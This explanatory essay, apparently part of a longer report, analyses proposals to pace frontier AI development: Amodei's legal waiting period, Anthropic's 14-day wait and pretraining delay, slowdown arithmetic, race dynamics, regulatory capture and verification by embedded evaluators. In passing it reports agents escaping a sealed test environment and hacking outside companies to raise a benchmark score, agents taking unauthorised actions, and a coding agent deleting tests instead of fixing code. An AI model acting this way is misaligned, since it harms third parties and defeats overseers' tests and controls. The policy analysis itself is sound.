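At the recent interval of ten weeks between releases, each leading company would release about ten models during a two-year takeoff. If outside evaluators had one week with each of one company's models, they would have about ten weeks of testing in total. With 20 business days per model, they would have about forty weeks, even though the takeoff would be equally slow.

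A careful company could run out of time because of a less careful one. Suppose it finds a dangerous fault in its AI and stops for six months to repair it, while a rival three months behind carries on. Halfway through the repair, the rival has an equally capable AI, which may have the same fault, and the careful company's instructions have no effect on it. The time the world has to make corrections then depends on the rival's decisions as well.

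Slow progress makes part of Herd's problem worse. While one group spends months questioning and repairing its AI, other groups can build their own, and the first group won't have the overwhelming advantage it would need to stop them. A slow takeoff therefore gives people a long time to correct AIs only if all the leading developers leave time for corrections, which is why there are proposals to make them wait together.

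## Waiting periods before an AI helps build its successor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a law requiring a company that trains a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Unlike an order to the AI, this law would bind the people in charge of it. They could use the wait to look for faults in the new model before it influenced its successor.

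### Why Amodei wants more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that capabilities must rise more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. His two reasons are an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July and the acceleration since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident involved OpenAI's agents breaking out of a sealed test environment, getting onto the internet and hacking the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

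The incident did little damage, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of more capable agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when people were already calling for one, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not deceive anyone competently or act coherently in the world. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the faults that researchers need to understand, so he believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Gillen would presumably ask whether researchers would spend that time on theory or on training away more visible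 faults.

In his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei calls a pause in development infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Amodei took his title from an open letter that employees of AI companies published on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. They asked the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Amodei and Pachocki both signed it. The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*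 (2026), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later.

The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that companies and governments should still prepare for one. If they wait until they need to slow down, he argues, they will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. He also quotes a statement in which OpenAI endorsed the letter's aim and said that AI might one day speed up development so much that the world would need to pace it.

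Within about five weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training after their agents took unauthorised actions. Fortune (2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the letter, though the incidents were themselves an obvious reason to pause. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), each team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old job. A pause that ends when the work is finished is better suited to correction than one that ends on a fixed date, provided the company judges its own work honestly.

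### What each rule forbids

In his November essay, Amodei proposes a fixed wait for the whole industry and announces a shorter one at Anthropic. Häggström (2026) quotes both passages in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The table compares these waits with Anthropic's delay in pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data.

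| | Proposed legal wait | Anthropic's own wait | Anthropic's pretraining delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Using the new model to make future frontier models more capable | Using the new model in research aimed at making future models more capable | Starting to pretrain the next generation |
| Models covered | Frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" | Each model that advances the frontier | Anthropic's next generation |
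| Start | After the model's development | When training ends | November 2026 |
| Length | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially | 14 days, possibly longer later | At least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| What may continue | Other uses of the model, and research with older models | Safety and security work with the model, and research with older models | All other research |

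This section follows Lifland's (2026) reading of when the legal wait starts, from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Parekh (2026) describes the exemption for safety and security work in *AI*, a newsletter article on the plan. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment, so the company could drop it.

A company could still release the new model during either waiting period. This could help with correction, because users supplied much of the useful information about past failures. A company could let the public use a model for 14 days, collect complaints, and only then allow the model to work on its successor. But Anthropic's faulty message routing took 30 days to correct and the forgetting bug in Claude Code took 15, so a 14-day wait would have been one day too short for even the quicker repair. A 60-day wait would easily have been long enough for both, but even 90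 days would have been too short for the goblin habit.

The wording leaves gaps. Anthropic's waiting period starts when training ends, so the rule does not clearly cover a partly trained version that is already better than any earlier model. The exemption for safety work is also hard to apply when the same work makes a model both safer and more capable, as when engineers teach a coding agent to fix its code instead of deleting the tests. And a company could try to avoid the legal wait by making a series of small upgrades, none "significantly" more capable than the last.

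The pretraining delay has a different purpose. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic will use it to protect the next model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are now moving, including several of the most senior people in capability research. Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

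### How much a wait slows progress

Suppose a company takes T days to build each generation of AI, and it needs the latest model for all the work. If it must wait W days before using that model, a generation takes T + W days, and the company keeps this share of its former pace:

T/(T + W).

The table gives the result for several values.

| Time to build a generation (T) | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
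|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 81% | 50% | 40% |
| 30 days | 68% | 33% | 25% |
| 7 days | 33% | 10% | 7% |
| 1 day | 7% | 2% | 1% |

A fixed wait therefore slows a fast takeoff the most. At roughly today's pace, Anthropic's 14-day wait would slow a company by about a fifth. If AI could build its successor in a week, the same wait would cut the company's speed by two-thirds. However quickly the AI worked, the company could build at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait.

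In the earlier example of a fast takeoff, capability doubled ten times in three weeks. If each doubling needed a new generation, a 14-day wait per generation would extend those three weeks to about five months, and a 90-day wait would extend them to more than two years. Even the shorter wait would turn a fast takeoff into a slow one, as long as no work bypassed it.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei calls the 14-day wait a small first step. The formula suggests this is fair for now, but the rule would become much stronger if AI research sped up and Anthropic kept to it. Faster research would also give the company much more reason to abandon the rule.

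### Work that continues during the wait

In practice, the previous model and the human researchers can continue the company's research during the wait. Suppose that together they work half as fast as they would with the new model. During a 90-day wait they would do 45 days' worth of a 60-day project, leaving 15 days of work for when the new model joins. A generation would then take 105 days instead of 150, and the company would keep 57% of its pace instead of the 40% it would keep if research stopped during the wait. With a 14-day wait it would keep 90%.

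The older model is a worse substitute when each generation is a large improvement. If the new model does research ten times as fast as everything the company may still use, the company gets only nine days' worth of the new model's work done during a 90-day wait. And if the company could build a generation in a week, several new models might be waiting at once, and the newest one it was allowed to use would fall further and further behind. So these leaks matter less in a fast takeoff than at today's pace.

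A company could also respond by putting more work into each generation. If it spent 120 days working on each model instead of 60, it would face half as many 90-day waits for the same amount of work, and would keep 57% of its pace even if all other work stopped during each wait. Engineers would then have fewer intermediate models to learn from, and each new model would be a bigger jump from the last, which would make it harder to correct AI gradually.

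Developers might also recover some of the lost time once the wait ends. In its analysis of overhangs, AI Impacts argues that a restriction leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly and developers can then largely catch up. A waiting period always ends suddenly. Researchers can queue experiments for the new model while they wait, but they have too few chips to run two weeks of experiments in an afternoon, so they would probably recover only part of the delay.

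Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has estimated the combined effect with a more detailed model. The model gives median delays to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
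| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates are very uncertain. Those for the legal wait generously assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Even then, it delays automated research by roughly the length of one waiting period. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay in pretraining sets automated research back by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so when pretraining starts in January the company can use whatever it has learned since November.

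Amodei, however, called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The two judgements are compatible, since a six-week delay can put a company behind its competitors without much changing when somebody builds dangerous AI.

### Rivals who do not wait

If a company waits and its rivals don't, its lead shrinks by the length of the wait with every generation. Suppose it starts three months ahead and each company needs 60 days to build a generation. With a 14-day wait, a rival catches up after about six generations, or 16 months. With a 90-day wait, the rival catches up after one generation. If both could build a generation in a week, the rival would catch up in four and a half months even with the 14-day wait.

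This may explain why Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own but wants 60 to 90 days for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström, a mathematician, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If AI escapes control after six more generations, he calculates, Anthropic's rule would delay this by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

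In the race model, a company that stops regardless of what its rivals do may lose the lead to a less careful one. Häggström replies that stopping would also raise public awareness, and the value of that is very hard to estimate. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

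A US law would not bind Chinese companies. According to Parekh, Amodei says US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese developers did not wait, two to four 90-day waits would use up that lead. Amodei wants tighter chip export controls to preserve the lead, and he also wants talks with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland thinks the risk will become very small only after many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how long alignment research will take.

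### Who should set the pace

Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, supported Amodei's September essay within hours, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with it. On the day of the November essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that they proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become, and that those limits could change over time.

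Some critics doubt that Anthropic is sincere. The company had already called in June for an option to slow or pause development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its stock market listing only days before that call. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". The pretraining delay is some evidence against these doubts, since it came less than two weeks after the listing and has a commercial cost.

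A related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against the November plan. Karpf, who studies technology and politics, had argued it more fully in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was already leading the race, and that Amodei wants the government to require practices the company has already adopted. He thinks Anthropic would revise the proposals if they got in its way, and that the industry should not design its own regulation.

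This charge applies less well to the legal wait than to the earlier proposals. The legal wait is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted, and it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not burden small competitors. Its effect on competition among those companies depends on what a model has to be "significantly" more capable than. If the comparison is with the best existing model, the leader has to wait while a rival that merely catches up does not. If each company's new model is compared with its own last one, everyone waits equally and the leader keeps its lead. Karpf's broader point, that a company should not choose its own speed limit, holds under either definition. It also supports legislation, which Amodei wants too.

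Companies that agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to such an agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Six days earlier, Amodei had acknowledged that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support. A law requiring each company to wait would avoid most of this problem because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

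Even people who want a legal limit disagree about its form. Amodei discusses two further options: a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and a ban on training or deploying models above certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is more enthusiastic about the ban because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Lifland prefers the cap. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but warns that risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over which models are dangerous. A fixed waiting period avoids such disputes, but it ends on schedule even if the company has found a fault and not yet repaired it.

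### Checking that a company has waited

To verify a waiting period, an outside inspector would need to know when training ended, whether the new model was capable enough for the rule to apply, and which model did each piece of research afterwards. Most of this information is available only inside the company, so the inspector would need access to unreleased models, training records and logs of how staff and agents used each model. The inspector would also need to check smaller models, because a company could train one on the new model's answers and use it for research during the wait.

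Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as employees. He calls this the key step for verifying any commitment about pace, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's engineers may eventually apply to join them, and that an evaluator paid equally well by the company's backers is not independent. He thinks the result could resemble the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, before Enron's collapse. Amodei's November plan partly addresses this objection, because it would make embedded evaluators mandatory and let the government block training or deployment inside a company.

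Verification between countries would be even harder, since China is unlikely to let American evaluators work inside its AI companies, and the United States is unlikely to let Chinese evaluators into its own. Outsiders could monitor chips more easily. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* points out that frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage over it. But a count of chips shows only how much computing a company could do. To enforce a waiting period, inspectors would also have to find out whether the company was using those chips to serve customers or to have the new model help design its successor.
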